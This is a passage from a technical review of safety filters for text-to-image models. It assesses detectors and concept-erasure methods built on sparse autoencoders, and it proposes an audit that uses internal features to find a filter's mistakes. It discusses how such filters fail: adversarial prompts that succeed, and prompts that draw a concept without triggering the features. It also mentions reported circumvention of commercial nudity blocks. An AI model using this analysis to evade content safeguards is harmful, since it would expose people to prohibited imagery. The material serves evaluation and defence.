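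Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, use a simpler signal, the noise the model predicts at step 5 of 50. Their method, In-Generation Detection, feeds this prediction to a five-layer classifier. They trained the classifier on 1,400 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, and 1,400 ordinary captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table shows percentages averaged over plain and adversarial prompts. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that a filter blocks when its cutoff is set to catch 95% of the unsafe ones.

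| Filter | What it reads | Accuracy | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Prompt embedding | 59.3 | 68.7 | 82.4 |
| GuardT2I | Prompt embedding | 58.5 | 92.0 | 36.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | Prompt text | 61.8 | 91.0 | 39.6 |
| In-Generation Detection | Predicted noise | 92.5 | 96.8 | 16.8 |

The accuracy column overstates the new detector's lead. Half the prompts were harmless, so a filter that allowed everything would score 50%. GuardT2I's accuracy was only a little higher, but its AUROC of 92.0% shows that it usually ranked unsafe prompts above harmless ones. Its cutoff was evidently wrong for this test. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their own classifier on prompts from the same two sources as the test.

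A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues labelled every I2P prompt unsafe and every COCO caption safe without checking the images. Many I2P prompts produce no nudity, as the tests of RECE showed, though some of these may produce violence. The classifier may have partly learned to distinguish the kinds of picture people request online from photographs of everyday things such as kitchens and buses. Its results by category fit this suspicion. Among the plain prompts, it did best on hate, with an AUROC of 99.7%, even though hate is hard to recognise in a picture, especially one the model has barely started generating.

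Even if the labels were right, the detector would raise too many false alarms for a public service. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, the detector would stop 95 of them at the table's cutoff, along with about 1,660 harmless requests, so only one blocked request in 18 would be unsafe. Users of OpenAI's image tools create 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, even a 1% false-alarm rate would stop about 40 million harmless images a week.

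### Sparse autoencoder features as prompt filters

Earlier audits used SAEs trained on the denoising network. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) instead train one on the text encoder and use it to decide which prompts need changing. They call the method Interpret-then-Deactivate.

To filter out a celebrity, the method takes the features that respond most strongly to the name and discards any that also respond to a list of concepts to keep, such as other celebrities and everyday captions. It multiplies the strengths of the remaining features by a number $\lambda$, usually negative, and decodes the result into a new embedding $\hat e$. The filter then measures how far $\hat e$ is from the original embedding $e$. Because the decoder is linear, the difference is

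$$e-\hat e=r+(1-\lambda)\sum_{i\in F}z_i\,w_i,$$

where $F$ is the set of selected features, $z_i$ and $w_i$ are their strengths and directions, and $r$ is the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct anyway. If the prompt doesn't activate the selected features, only $r$ is left.

Suppose $r$ has length 1, $\lambda=-2$, and a prompt activates one selected feature with strength 2. The second term then has length $3\times2=6$. If it is perpendicular to $r$, the squared distance is 37, compared with 1 for a prompt that doesn't activate the feature. A cutoff between 1 and 37 separates the two prompts. The generator receives the changed embedding when the squared distance is above the cutoff, and the original embedding otherwise.

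The formula also suggests two ways the filter can fail. If the SAE reconstructs an unusual prompt badly, $r$ is large, and the filter may mistake the prompt for one that contains the concept. The filter would also miss a prompt that leads the model to draw the concept without activating the selected features.

In tests on celebrities and artists, Tian and colleagues set the cutoff low enough to catch every target, and the filter still flagged fewer than 5% of 10,000 prompts from real users. Some of those may have been correctly flagged, since real users do ask for celebrities. A false alarm also does less harm here than in a filter that refuses requests, because the user still gets a picture. After the method erased 50 celebrities, the FID between the new and original images for these prompts was 0.91, compared with 4.18 for the next-best method.

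Nudity is a harder test because a prompt can lead to it without naming it. On the I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts detected fell from 743 to 18. (The paper's table gives the original total as 73, but its entries add up to 743.) Only detections of male genitals increased, from 7 to 10. A search for adversarial prompts succeeded in 12.6% of cases, compared with 76.1% for ESD. These figures measure the combined effect of the filter and the changed embeddings, so they don't show how often the filter recognised a prompt that would lead to nudity.

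The SAE has more than 500,000 features, but Tian and colleagues trained it in under an hour on one graphics card. Using the SAE adds about 0.2% to the time it takes to generate an image, however many concepts the developer lists.

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, also train an SAE on the text encoder, but their method doesn't first decide whether a prompt contains the concept. It encodes a description of the concept $x_C$ and adds the decoded features to the embedding $x$ of the user's prompt:

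$$x_{\text{steered}}=x+W_d\big(\lambda\,\operatorname{Enc}(x_C)\big).$$

A negative $\lambda$ pushes the picture away from the concept. For nudity, the description is a list of words such as "naked" and "topless". On I2P, the share of images with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%, compared with 0.45% for TraSCE, the best earlier method, and generation was about five times faster. Adversarial prompts succeeded 4.28% of the time on average across four sets, compared with 5.75% for TraSCE and 87.05% for the unprotected model.

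The I2P result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on I2P prompts. On the adversarial Ring-A-Bell set, the rate was 7.02%, compared with 0.70% for MACE. Steering every prompt also slightly reduces image quality for harmless ones, and the FID for COCO captions rose from 16.71 to 18.67.

Both methods take their features from the prompt alone, so neither filter can respond to what a particular seed or an uploaded photograph adds to the image. Anyone who runs an open model can also remove either filter.

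### Using features to find a filter's mistakes

An auditor can use internal features to check a filter that wasn't built from them. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Assemble a varied set of prompts. It should include plain requests for the concept, indirect descriptions, adversarial prompts, ordinary users' prompts, and harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as classical statues or people in swimwear.
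2. Generate images from each prompt with several seeds. Record each filter's decision, but don't let it stop the generation.
3. Record how strongly the concept's features respond in the denoising network, using a cutoff chosen on other prompts.
4. Have people label the cases where the features and the filter disagree, without telling them which of the two raised the alarm. They should also label random samples of the cases where both agree.

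The table shows invented results for a nudity filter and 10,000 images.

| Features | Filter | Images | Labelled by hand | Labelled as nudity | Estimated total with nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Blocks | 900 | 100 | 95 | 855 |
| Active | Silent | 300 | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Inactive | Blocks | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Inactive | Silent | 8,600 | 860 | 2 | 20 |

About 1,035 images contain nudity. The filter blocks 895 of them (86%) and misses 140. The features are active in 300 of the images that the filter lets through, and 120 of these (40%) contain nudity. Across all the images that the filter lets through, 1.6% contain nudity, so labelling 300 at random would find about five of the filter's mistakes.

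An auditor could easily neglect the last row, because the features and the filter agree there. If the auditor skipped it, the filter would appear to catch 88% of the nudity, and any kind of nudity that both miss would go undetected. The row's total is also the least certain, because two cases in a sample of 860 are consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 72 in the full 8,600.

The other 180 images that had active features but that the filter did not flag are harmless, so the auditor should not count them as filter errors. The features may respond to skin or swimwear, or the model may have represented nudity at an early step and then drawn something else. Inactive features are not conclusive either, so the auditor should run a linear probe as well.

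The auditor should also compare the features with a simpler method, which is to run another image classifier on the same 10,000 pictures. If the classifier finds as many of the filter's mistakes for the same amount of labelling, the auditor doesn't need the model's activations. This seems quite likely for a filter on finished images, because the classifier has access to everything the user would see. Features are more likely to be useful for prompt filters and mid-generation detectors, where they could help explain a mistake. For example, if the text encoder's features are inactive but the denoising network's features are active, the concept probably came from the seed, an uploaded picture or an association the denoising network had learned.

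The second check has to be independent of the filter. Checking Interpret-then-Deactivate with its own SAE would miss the prompts that fail to activate the selected features, which are the ones the auditor most needs to find. An SAE trained on the denoising network would be better, though the filter and the denoising network still depend on the same encoded prompt.

### Closed services

Outsiders can't run this audit on a commercial service because they see only an image or a refusal. They don't know which filter stopped a request, what the model would have drawn without the filters, or how its features responded.

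Outside tests can still measure how often unsafe images reach users. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives a safe rate of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on a benchmark of unsafe prompts. It concludes that Nano Banana Pro modifies prompts to produce milder images, while Seedream either blocks a request or lets very disturbing images through. The rates come directly from the outputs, but the explanation for Nano Banana Pro is an inference, because a model trained on filtered data or with some concepts erased could also produce a milder image than the prompt asked for. In October 2026, researchers reported getting explicit images from current OpenAI and Google generators (Kern, 2026, *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*).

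The provider therefore has to run the disagreement audit itself, give an auditor white-box access, or divide the work with the auditor. If they divided it, the auditor would choose the prompts in secret and label the images, while the provider would run the model and return each filter's decision and the feature strengths. The auditor wouldn't need a copy of the weights, but would have to trust the provider's numbers or watch the provider rerun a random sample with the same seeds. For child sexual abuse material, even a provider would need legal authorisation to switch the filters off and generate the images.

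A provider can publish results for a single filter without giving anyone access to the generator. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, covering offline tests, performance in live use and known limitations. Similar figures for each filter in an image service would let outsiders see which one blocks the most prohibited content.

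Such results can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card describes safety classifiers at the first stage, while the card for version 2.5 describes checks by a language model. OpenAI released version 2.6 less than two months after publishing the 2.5 card. An auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the generator or a filter, because a new generator can produce unsafe images that the old filters never had to detect.
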